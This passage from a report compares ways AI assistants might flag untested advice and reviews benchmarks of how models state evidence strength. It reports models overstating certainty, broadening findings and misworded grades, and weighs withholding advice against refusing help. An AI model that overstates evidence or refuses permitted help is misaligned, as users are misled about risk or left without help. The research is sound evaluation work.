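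OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point, and it could fix much of this by grading each recommendation and adding a grade for "never tried". The scale's dependence on the papers the search returns would be harder to fix. A search about the timetable would find papers on naps, light and shift work, and the software would have to detect that none tested the plan.

### Separate ratings for the evidence and the answer

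Trip Database, another medical search engine, designed two separate ratings for its AskTrip service because weak evidence can still support a careful and useful answer. Each uses a scale from 1 to 3. The evidence strength rating reflects the type of studies, their consistency, their directness and any known flaws in their methods. The answer quality rating reflects whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions.

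In Trip's example, someone asks whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as regular petroleum jelly. The evidence scores 1 because the closest article in the search results is about a different concentration for an unrelated condition. But the answer's quality scores 3 because it explains what salicylic acid does to the skin and says that nobody has compared the two products directly. A single grade would not show this difference between the evidence and the answer.

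But the example also shows how an evidence rating can mislead. Yellow soft paraffin is a form of petroleum jelly, and adding a drug to it makes a different product. A pharmacist would be sure of that without any trial, but a user who sees the lowest evidence rating could wrongly conclude that the answer is in doubt.

For the nurse's timetable, the two ratings would separate an honest answer from an overconfident one:

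> Move your four-hour block forty minutes later each day for twelve days. I don't know of any study that has tested this timetable. *Evidence base: 1 out of 3. Answer quality: 3 out of 3.*

Without the second sentence, the evidence rating would stay the same and the quality rating should fall.

Trip initially also showed a coloured overall score, which misled at least two readers. Trip Database (2026) reported in September that a clinician had asked about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The answer described the treatment as investigational, but a green box beside it read "Good". The clinician and a medical student at first thought that AskTrip's answer favoured the treatment more than a rival tool's did. The box showed confidence in AskTrip's cautious answer. A librarian commented that Trip's original search tool already used colours to show where a source falls in the hierarchy of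 evidence, which made the misreading hard to avoid.

According to Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026), Trip removed the coloured score about a week later and kept two neutral ratings. Two confused readers are too few to show how common the mistake was, but both had medical training, which most people who ask a chatbot about their sleep lack.

### Confidence in words or numbers

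Evidence grades help little when no studies address a question, as with most relationship advice. An assistant can state its confidence on any question. The nurse most wants to know whether the plan will help her, and the assistant's confidence is the closest measure of that.

> Limiting your time in bed will probably help this month. I'd put the chance at about 70%. I'm less sure about the four-hour block, perhaps 50%. The twelve-day timetable should make the change to nights easier, and I'd give that about 70% as well.

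In their published rules, developers already ask AI assistants to be honest about uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed honesty and transparency among five core values since October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character, but the two documents set similar expectations about uncertainty.

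Neither requirement obliges an assistant to state evidential status as such. The answer above would satisfy both if the percentages were the model's real estimates.

Other parts of the Spec could perhaps support a duty to disclose whether advice is established or untested, though this takes some interpretation. According to Newsroom America, the value of care includes following relevant professional norms, and medical ethics requires doctors to explain how an innovative treatment differs from the standard one. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

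An earlier version, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), had more detailed rules. The assistant was supposed to express uncertainty whenever this would or should influence the user's behaviour, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. It was supposed to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. The listed causes of uncertainty included gaps in knowledge, outdated information and an unpredictable future, but the list did not mention untested advice separately. The closest rule on evidential status was the ban on lying by omission, which covered deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Presenting an invented timetable as standard treatment arguably breaks that rule, if the assistant knows that it invented the timetable.

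The October 2025 version also ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for a factual question, such as the population of Paraguay, but less well for advice if a status label counts as a hedge. If the timetable works, the assistant would have ranked higher by recommending it without admitting that nobody had tried it, although the nurse had good reason to want that information beforehand. OpenAI added that the ranking was no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, but did not distinguish doubt about whether advice will work from a statement about the evidence for it.

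The October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec retired most of the detailed style guidance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI states that it aims for models to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Deciding how to signal that advice is untested would be a reasonable test of that judgement.

The main objection is that the sample answer gives the standard treatment and the timetable the same 70%, which hides how differently they have been tested. A defender of confidence statements can reply that the assistant should also give its reasons, as in "I'd say 70%, but I'm reasoning from studies of naps and light, and I don't know of anyone who has followed this plan." That is a good answer, but it works because it adds a status label to the number.

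### Sources for the user to judge

An assistant could instead show its sources and leave the judgement to the user, who then doesn't have to trust the assistant's own rating. The nurse can open a guideline herself or take it to her doctor, and a specialist who disagrees with an automatic grade can see what it was based on.

Some medical tools also indicate the kind of source they cite. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes a reference list that highlights sources that are highly relevant, new or from top journals. Trip Database's *Understanding the strength of evidence in our clinical Q&A system* (2025) describes an earlier Trip scheme that sorted references into "essential" ones such as national guidelines, "desirable" ones such as systematic reviews, "other" and "AI".

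In this style, the nurse's answer would contain the same instructions as before, followed by a list:

> For the fixed rising time, see the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's 2021 guideline. For the four-hour block, see a 2026 trial of online counselling with 66 shift workers. For the twelve-day timetable, see studies of naps, light and relaxation.

The list would mislead her even if every source were real and relevant, because it makes all three instructions look equally well supported. The studies in the last sentence tested only parts of the timetable, and she would have to open the shift-work trial to learn that it did not show that counselling worked better than a waiting list. Marking a source as prestigious doesn't help, because an assistant can cite an excellent guideline for a plan that the guideline doesn't cover.

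The assistant could add a line to each source on whom the researchers studied and what they found. It could also write beside the timetable, "None of these studies tested the whole plan." These additions would fix the list, but they would still rely on the assistant to judge the evidential status for her.

### How the assistant knows each statement

Another approach labels each statement by where it came from. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) takes its categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that began classifying valid sources of knowledge around the second century. The system is for AI agents that use tools such as email and web search. The table applies its six categories to the nurse's case, assuming she has uploaded her roster.

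| How the assistant knows | What the software checks | Possible statement to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in a tool's output | That the statement matches the output | "Your roster has nine night shifts next month." |
| Inferred from that output | That the premises are in the output | "You'll need to sleep during the day after those shifts." |
| Compared with a similar case | That the comparison is valid | "Regular sleep helps day workers, so a regular four-hour block should help you." |
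| Reported by an outside source | That the agent actually opened the source | "The American Academy of Sleep Medicine strongly recommends CBT-I." |
| Absent from the results | That the search returned nothing | "My search found no trial of this timetable." |
| Ungrounded | Nothing, so the software flags it | "Forty minutes a day is slow enough for your body clock." |

Basu tested a system in which the software that runs the tools keeps a signed record of every search or other action. The language model cannot forge these records. It tags its own statements, and the software compares the tags with the records. The system treats an answer without tags as entirely ungrounded. Claude models supplied the tags about 92% of the time, GPT-4 about 88% and open-weight models about 85%. In a test on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted error, the system caught 91.3% of false statements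 that a search had found nothing.

The check on absent results is especially useful for new advice. An assistant can hardly prove that nobody has tried the timetable, but software can confirm that a particular search returned no results. This is weaker evidence, since a badly worded search can also return none, but it is checkable. The comparison category is close to extrapolation, and its check is the hardest because someone has to decide whether day workers and night workers are similar enough.

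The categories show where a statement came from, not its evidential status. A blog about home remedies and a national guideline both count as outside sources, and the check confirms only that the agent opened them. For an inference, the software checks that the premises exist but not that the conclusion follows. An agent could therefore infer a bad timetable from true statements about naps, and the timetable would pass.

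Rules from CEBMa (2026), the Center for Evidence-Based Management, come closer to a status label. Users can paste them into an assistant's settings. The assistant should then separate established facts from plausible interpretations and its own reasoning. When it discusses research, it should indicate whether a point rests on meta-analyses or randomised trials, a single study, expert opinion or "your own reasoning". The nurse might then read:

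> Many randomised trials support limiting your time in bed and getting up at a fixed time. I know of only a few small trials of the four-hour block, and their results were mixed. The twelve-day timetable is my own reasoning, and I don't know of any study that has tested it.

This version probably gives her more information than any of the others, and she doesn't have to learn a scale to understand it. But nothing checks it, so a model could describe its own invention as expert opinion, since the two sound alike. CEBMa itself warns that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are unsuitable for questions about research evidence, and recommends specialised search tools, so it seems odd to ask the same assistants to state evidence levels. The assistant could use sentences like these while software verifies the parts that depend on a search, which would answer part of this objection.

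### Warnings only when the stakes are high

CEBMa also asks the assistant to flag every statistic it is not 100% confident in, which would put a caveat on nearly every number. An assistant could instead answer plainly and mention the status of advice only when it could affect an important decision.

> Until your night shifts start, you could limit your time in bed and get up at the same time every day. You could then move a four-hour block of sleep forty minutes later each day for twelve days. I don't know of anyone who has tested this timetable, and you could be dangerously sleepy on the drive home after your first few nights, so it would be safer to get a lift if you can.

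The argument for using labels sparingly is that people have limited attention. If 1,000 people each spend five seconds reading a warning, they spend about 83 minutes in total. That time is wasted if the warning is about sunglasses, but well spent if one exhausted nurse decides not to drive. Frequent warnings also do less visible harm, because people who have skipped twenty trivial ones may skip the one about driving.

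Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note that drafts text for a model's guidelines, proposes a related threshold for raising new points. The note is about ethical considerations and how people make decisions, not evidential status. It suggests that the threshold should depend on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. Before challenging how a user has framed a decision, an assistant should consider whether the user would thank it, "either now or in hindsight". The note warns that assistants that raise too many points become annoying or preachy.

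The stakes are also a sensible basis for deciding when to label the status of advice, but the user's receptiveness is not. Someone excited about an invented plan may need to hear that nobody has tested it more than anyone else, even though they may be the least willing to listen. It is better to consider whether the user would want the warning in hindsight, as a nurse who nearly fell asleep at the wheel certainly would.

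A more basic problem with sparse labels is that a missing warning is ambiguous. The suggestion might be established practice, or it might be untested but harmless. If the assistant doesn't recognise that it invented the suggestion, the missing warning will look like reassurance. The assistant may also misjudge the stakes because it doesn't know whether the nurse drives home or takes the bus.

The assistant could ask her how she gets home. It could also tell her that any advice it doesn't flag comes from standard treatment, so that the absence of a flag has a definite meaning. But it would then have to flag every departure from standard treatment, including the sunglasses, and the labels would become more frequent.

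### Established practice only

In high-stakes matters, an assistant could leave out untested ideas altogether.

> CBT-I is the recommended first treatment for long-lasting insomnia. Until your night shifts start, I suggest keeping a sleep diary, limiting your time in bed and getting up at the same time every day. I don't know of an established plan for changing to rotating nights, so I won't suggest one. I recommend talking to your occupational health service or a sleep clinic before you start.

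If an assistant withholds an untested plan, users can't misread its label. This matters most when the plan could seriously harm a small minority. For example, losing sleep can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. An invented sleep schedule might harm some of them before anyone notices a pattern, and the label "untested" would not tell them that they were at particular risk.

The rule hurts people whose case no guideline covers. The nurse will start her night shifts with or without a plan, and if the assistant refuses to help, she may make one up or find a worse one online. OpenEvidence says that formal reviews cover only a fraction of clinical questions, so her situation is hardly unusual. In relationship advice, the rule would leave the assistant with almost nothing to offer.

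Sticking to guidelines doesn't even guarantee that the advice is established, since the fixed rising time becomes an extrapolation once her shifts rotate.

Withholding a plan makes sense when recommending it has a negative expected value. In this calculation, the benefit of a plan that works is 1, the harm of one that fails is *h*, and having no plan counts as 0. If the plan works with probability *p*, the expected value of recommending it is *p* − (1 − *p*)*h*. With the assistant's estimate of 70%, this is positive as long as *h* is below about 2.3. The harm from two more weeks of poor sleep would probably be below that limit, whereas the harm from a car crash would be far above it. The 70% is a guess, which is a reason to leave some margin.

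The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's position as being that the model should warn people about a bad idea and then let them decide. That weighs against withholding a plan from a user who understands the risk and would bear most of it herself.

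Supporters of the restriction can limit it to cases where the potential harm is severe or irreversible and a professional is available. An assistant would then decline to invent a schedule for coming off an antidepressant or a plan for putting a whole pension into one asset. It could still give the nurse her timetable, along with the warning about driving and a clear statement that the timetable is untested.

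### Facts that would settle the choice

Most of these designs work only if a model can recognise when its advice is new. This is especially important for sparse warnings, because users may read a missing warning as approval. Keeping to established practice also depends on it, since a model that mistakes its own invention for standard treatment will offer it anyway. If models are poor at this, designers should favour signals that someone else can check, such as a list of sources or a record of a search that found nothing.

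Readers benefit from a letter grade only if they know what it rates, and from a source only if they open and understand it. A short statement like the one under CEBMa's rules may be enough for most questions if readers understand it and act on it. But if they ignore or misread even plain sentences about status, there is a much stronger case for leaving out dangerous untested advice.

It is also unclear whether developers can train a model to label new advice as untested without teaching it to hedge everything. If a model labels all its advice untested, it will never miss a new suggestion, but the label carries no information. Suppose that one suggestion in five is new. If the model labels every suggestion, a labeled one has a 20% chance of being new, the same as it would without the label. If the model labels 90% of the new suggestions and only 10% of the others, that chance rises to about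 69%.

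## Tests of whether models state the strength of evidence correctly

Most of the proposed signals assume that a model can at least report an existing grade for the strength of evidence. The model has to find or remember the grade and word its advice to match. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with reference answers. Nearly all of these benchmarks come from medicine, where panels have already graded the evidence.

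### The right grade in the wrong words

The most direct test is *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which appeared in late November. It has 65 questions, drawn from 50 Cochrane reviews, about how a treatment affects a particular outcome in a particular group. The reviews first came out between July and October 2026, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory, although 18 questions had an earlier review with the same conclusion. Four open-weight models (Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Super, Muse Glimmer and Ornith 1.5) worked as agents. They searched two databases of medical papers, read abstracts, and wrote answers that gave the effect, its size, the GRADE certainty rating, the harms and the sources.

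An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, then marked each answer against a rubric. An answer could earn up to 12 points:

- 3 for the direction of the effect and 2 for its size
- 2 for naming the certainty within one level of the review's rating
- 1 for wording that matches the exact level, and 1 for a reason the review gives for lowering its rating
- 2 for relevant sources and 1 for the harms

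Penalties ranged from 2 points for refusing to answer to 6 for citing a source the agent had never retrieved. *Overclaiming*, stating a claim more strongly than its evidence allows, carried a 3-point penalty, but only if the stated certainty was more than one level too high or the answer presented the effect as proven. The final score was the net total divided by the maximum, so an answer that was right except for its wording scored 11/12, or about 0.92. An agent could therefore have an excellent average and still mislead readers about the evidence.

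In the open condition, each agent tried every question three times, for 780 runs, and could search for the review itself. Average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90. The agents named the certainty within one level in 96% to 98% of runs, but worded the effect wrongly for that certainty in 19% to 33%. In 92% of the runs with faulty wording, the answer also named an acceptable grade. For example, an answer might say that the certainty was low and then state that the treatment "makes little or no difference", when low certainty calls for "may make little or no difference".

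The success rate for naming the grade is less impressive than it looks, because the rubric accepts answers one level too high or too low. An agent that answered "moderate" every time would pass 55 of the 65 questions, or 85%.

Most of the wording errors involved evidence of low or moderate certainty. The table omits one question, on which the review found no evidence.

| Certainty in the review | Questions | Wording the rubric requires | Runs with wrong wording |
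|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | A plain statement | 10% |
| Moderate | 23 | "probably" or "likely" | 29% |
| Low | 20 | "may" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | 9 | "very uncertain" | 5% |

Agents that tend to state findings without hedging will make few mistakes on high-certainty evidence, where an unhedged statement is correct. Very low-certainty evidence may also be easy, because "the evidence is very uncertain" is often the review's main conclusion, and an agent can hardly report the result without saying so.

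In the open condition, 78% of the answers with faulty wording were too strong. Agents that had read the review still overstated its findings in 18% of their answers. However, 92 of the 202 overstatements across both conditions were unqualified claims of little or no difference, and Gumus leaves physicians to decide whether those count as errors.

In the second condition, the software hid the review and all other Cochrane reviews, and limited searches to papers available when the reviewers searched. Each agent tried 40 of the questions once. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because 43 of the 160 runs ended without an answer. In a sample of 17 failed answers, 10 now stated a lower certainty than the review, and only 2 overclaimed. The cautious answers accurately reported what the agents could find, so it would be harsh to call them mistakes. But when the wording itself was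 wrong, it was still too strong 55% of the time.

Models can also understate the strength of evidence by relying on an outdated source. In one run in the open condition, Qwen3.8 read a 2020 Cochrane review. The review's record included a note that newer reviews now covered the question, but the model did not look for them. It reported low certainty, whereas the current review found high-certainty evidence that the treatment makes no difference.

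Gumus drafted the rubrics alone, and when the results appeared, physicians had not yet checked them or graded any answers. AI models classified the errors, though a second judge from another model family found almost the same rate of wording errors (27.7% of answers, against 26.3%). The test included no leading commercial model, so the rates may not apply to the assistants that most people use.

### Grades from memory

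Assistants often answer without searching, and then they have to recall how good the evidence is. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this with questions drawn from 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews. Given only the question, GPT-5 picked the correct one of five categories of evidence quality 38.8% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 32.1% of the time. The test was stricter than Gumus's because it required an exact match. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which another model, GPT-4o, produced from the abstracts. When the researchers checked 100 of its questions and answers by hand, 86% were fully consistent with the source.

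Wang and Chen also used guidelines from the American Heart Association, in which every recommendation has a level of evidence. Level A means several randomised trials or a meta-analysis, B means a single randomised trial or non-randomised studies, and C means limited data or expert opinion. GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence behind each recommendation from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 for level A, about 3.9 for level B and 3.6 to 3.8 for level C.

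The average ratings are in the right order, and Wang and Chen conclude that the ratings reflect the guidelines' own hierarchy. But they would be nearly useless as labels for users, because all three averages round to 4 out of 5. A user would see the same rating for an expert's opinion as for a treatment supported by several randomised trials. Within level B, the model did not clearly separate randomised trials from other studies.

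Models are also much better at recognising advice than at naming its source. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) built a conversation around each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 recognised the recommendation in 71% to 90% of the conversations, but could name the guideline in only 4% to 30%. When the models had to give the advice themselves, they followed the recommendation in 22% to 63% of cases. The dataset records the level of evidence for each recommendation, but the researchers did not ask the models to state it.

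An assistant answering from memory is therefore more likely to be right if it tells the nurse "guidelines recommend this" than if it names the guideline. It would do better to look the guideline up, which would also give it the grade.

Giving a model the source can help a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave models research papers on microbes and cancer and asked them to extract and appraise the evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers, though this is still compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted information seven times, and some of these errors affected its appraisal of how strong a paper's evidence was.

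A model that grades evidence poorly from memory may not have learned how strong the evidence is, or it may have learned this but fail to state it. Tayebi Arasteh examined these two possibilities by comparing models' internal and stated grades.

### Certainty that changes in rewriting

An assistant usually rewrites its sources for the user, and it can easily drop a "may" in the process. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original in either direction. Five models rewrote single sentences, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, without being told which version was the original.

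To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed only weakly with one another, which shows how subjective the task is. Still, the judge's ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical person's.

| Task | Rewrites in which certainty changed (range across the five models) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38% to 64% |
| Rewrite the finding as a news report | 44% to 75% |
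| Paraphrase a sentence from a radiology report | 24% to 38% |
| Simplify the radiology sentence for a patient | 13% to 27% |

Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often. Llama also lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. Tentative findings were the most likely to be overstated, and every model except GPT-5.4 nano made at least half of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain. One radiology report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a widened space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

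Repeated paraphrasing can make a text's claims sound increasingly certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. The build-up matters because advice often passes through several versions before it reaches a user, for example from a paper to a search summary to the assistant's answer.

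The first of those versions may already be too strong. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, so an assistant that reads only the abstract sees a stronger version of the claim. This finding rests on one model's ratings and a single publisher. But EvidenceAgentBench may not catch this problem, because its agents read abstracts and Gumus also drafted the rubrics from abstracts. If an abstract overstated its review's findings, an agent that copied it would get full marks.

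Larger models also change the certainty of findings. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of the findings it rewrote as news and 27% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, and GPT-5.4 did so in 46% and 19%. Human journalists changed the certainty less often by this measure, in 24% of the published news versions of the same findings, although they had not been asked to preserve the meaning and may have had other information.

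Belem and colleagues also told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. This reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%, averaged over the five models, and the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced out, but about two in five answers still misstated the certainty, and the balance doesn't help the people who receive those answers.

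### Results that reach beyond the study

A summary can keep every "may" from the original and still mislead readers about whom the evidence covers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) come closest to testing whether models extend findings beyond the evidence without saying so. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a result. A summary might broaden, for example, a trial's finding that most of its participants on night shifts slept better with a therapy.

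- A *generic* statement drops the quantity and describes a whole category: "Night-shift workers sleep better with the therapy."
- A change from past to present tense turns what happened in one sample into something that holds now: "Most night-shift workers in the programme sleep better."
- An *action-guiding* statement turns a result into advice: "Night-shift workers should try the therapy."

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. In the models' summaries of those abstracts, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies reduced Claude's count to 24 but raised DeepSeek's to 87, ChatGPT-4o's to 80 and Llama's to 93. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared OpenAI and DeepSeek models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal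 Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

The study measured whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the broader claim was true. "CBT-I improves sleep" is generic and in the present tense, but hundreds of trials support it. A summary of one study should never make a broader claim than the study did, because the user asked what that study found. But an adviser has to generalise from the participants to the person asking. The nurse's assistant could reasonably generalise from day workers to night workers, but it should have told her it was doing so.

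There seems to be no direct repeat of this test on models from 2026. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up on how people and models interpret such statements, suggests an explanation for the earlier result. Two leading models interpreted generic statements more broadly than scientists did, so they may broaden a result without detecting that they have changed it. Belem and colleagues also tested whole academic abstracts and found that rewrites raised the certainty of claims 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This measures certainty rather than scope, but it suggests that newer models still tend to overstate research.

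The two studies had conflicting results on one possible remedy, lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that the lowest setting made changes in certainty more common. Reducing randomness may keep a summary closer to the scope of the study it summarizes while making its tone more confident, or the results may differ because of the models and tasks used.

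### Words for likelihood and words for uncertainty

A plan's chance of success and the amount of evidence behind that chance need separate words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could choose words for both. It used Beta distributions, like those representing the nurse's two plans, and varied the most likely value from 5% to 95% and the size of the imaginary sample behind it from 50 to 950 cases. Each model saw 100 numbers drawn from a distribution, then chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

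The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether a model uses stronger words for larger values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the sample size. Giving them the most likely value and the sample size directly did not improve their scores, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing words rather than working out the statistics.

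The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. It deducts points for phrases that a model never uses, even though avoiding "completely certain" is often sensible. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the uncertainty words against the spread of each distribution instead of the sample size, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

The test also leaves out very small samples, where a status label matters most. Even with the smallest sample of 50, a distribution centred near 50% has a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" is a reasonable description. The assistant's reasoning about the twelve-day timetable provided as much evidence as perhaps 3 cases. The study did not test whether a model would choose a different word for a sample that small.

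Users may also understand a word differently from how a model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier research in psychology. They then fitted a probability to each phrase based on how often GPT-4o was right when it used that phrase in answers to science questions. People take "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the fitted value for GPT-4o was about 36%. For "almost certain", the figures were 92% for people and 68% for GPT-4o. They were much closer for "confident", at 90% and 84%.

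The individual figures are probably rough, since "likely" came out at exactly zero and "can" got the same value as "very likely". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the values come from one set of questions. Still, the method shows that developers shouldn't assume a model's "very likely" is as reliable as a person's. The comparison covers only confidence, not evidential status.

### Questions without an established answer

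*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few benchmarks that go beyond what guidelines cover. Its software generated 92 questions based on an American guideline on lung cancer, and seven describe cases that the evidence covers only in part. An example of this type is how to manage a small, hazy lung nodule in a patient in the second trimester of pregnancy, for which guidelines give no direct recommendation. A good answer has to extrapolate, recommend something practical and acknowledge the gap in the evidence.

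GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual questions and 0.68 on clinical decisions that the guideline fully supports, but only 0.45 on these seven questions. The four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, scored below 0.35. Claude Opus 4 also made dangerous errors more often, although with seven questions this increase reflects only a handful of mistakes. The scores combine many requirements, such as naming the right treatment and adding follow-up details. A model could therefore lose points for an incomplete plan even if it was open about the missing evidence, or gain points for a good plan that it presented as standard care.

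Chen and colleagues excluded cases with no adequate evidence. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs a defensible answer key, but it removes the cases where a model would have to invent something.

Wang and Chen's test included such cases, because Cochrane reviewers sometimes conclude that there is too little evidence to answer a question. GPT-5 correctly answered "no evidence" for only 37% of these, and it was right 30% of the times it gave that answer. About 12% of all the questions had that answer, so the model's verdict was better than chance but far too unreliable to serve as a label. Even in these cases, the reviewers were assessing a treatment that somebody had proposed and usually studied. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model tells the user that a plan it devised itself is new.

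They also leave financial and relationship advice almost untouched. The closest any of them comes to investment is a scenario about gambling odds, one of six in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' test. Belem and colleagues name financial text as an area for future work. Their method would transfer easily, since a developer could give a model the back-tested results of a trading strategy and check whether its summary still describes them as hypothetical. A summary that omitted that word would mislead an investor, much as one that omits "may" misleads a patient.

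Relationship advice usually has no evidence grade to compare an answer with. Experienced counsellors could instead sort suggestions into those that most of them would make and those that none of them had seen before. Researchers could then test a model by comparing its description of each suggestion's status with the counsellors' judgements. The same approach would work for the nurse's timetable if sleep specialists searched for earlier trials of it. The test would need to mix new suggestions with established ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling everything untested.

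## Whether a model can tell that its advice is new

An assistant has to detect that the nurse's timetable is untested before it can label it that way. Tayebi Arasteh studied a related ability by checking whether models carry information about the strength of evidence but leave it out of their answers.

### Evidence grades inside a model

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from these numbers. Tayebi Arasteh's probe took the activations at the last word of a medical claim. For each possible grade, it multiplied every activation by a weight, added up the results and converted the totals into probabilities. It learned the weights from thousands of claims with known grades, and the language model stayed unchanged.

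The study collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had ratings under one of three schemes, which Tayebi Arasteh converted to a single scale of high, moderate, low and very low. The probe was trained on 14,425 graded claims and tested on 3,093 others. The 22 open-weight models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included general, medical and reasoning models. Each model also had to grade every test claim in words.

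Median accuracy was 47% for grades read from the activations and 22% for grades the models stated. Picking one of the four grades at random would be right 25% of the time. Showing the models eight graded examples did not change the median. Six models gave no usable answers without examples, so they are not included in the 22%.

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that they don't express. The gap between 47% and 22% probably exaggerates how much they leave unexpressed. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so a classifier that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the probe. The probe could learn from its training claims how common each grade was, but the models had no access to that information.

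The grades were also unusual, because about 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, where the grade depended on how a single trial ranked against the others for risk of bias. A model might reasonably rate a claim "high" because many other trials support it, and that would count as an error in the study.

Rank correlation is a better comparison because always answering "low" gains nothing on it. It measures whether claims with stronger evidence tended to get higher grades, with 1 meaning a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. The median correlation with the true grades was 0.34 for the probe and −0.03 for the stated grades, so the activations contained some information that the answers lacked.

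But much of that information was in the wording of the claims. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters scored 78.9 at separating the grades, compared with a median of 71.8 for the probes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding the activations to the word counts made the result worse for all 22 models. This is a serious problem for detecting new advice, because an assistant can describe an invented timetable in the vocabulary of a guideline.

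When trained on two of the three grading schemes, the probe also did little better than chance on the third, scoring 52. On medical topics missing from its training data, its median score was 58, with scores ranging from 39 for excessive drinking to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores came from topics where all the claims had the same source, so those scores could reflect the source rather than the evidence.

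The smallest model gave the best probe results and the reasoning models gave the worst, so this ability doesn't seem to improve as models become more capable. But all 22 models were well behind the 2026 frontier, and stronger models may state grades more accurately. Better prompts or some extra training might also have narrowed the gap.

A developer could still use a probe, or the word counter, which needs less computation, to pick out weakly supported medical claims for a person to check. But both might miss a new idea, because every graded claim in the study came from a trial or a review panel, and none was an untried plan.

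### Models as judges of new ideas

Researchers have tested more directly whether models can recognise new ideas, but with scientific proposals instead of personal advice. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Schopf and Färber kept papers whose reviewers closely agreed on originality and converted the reviewers' ratings to a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models then scored 277 of the ideas, with access to the titles and abstracts of related papers.

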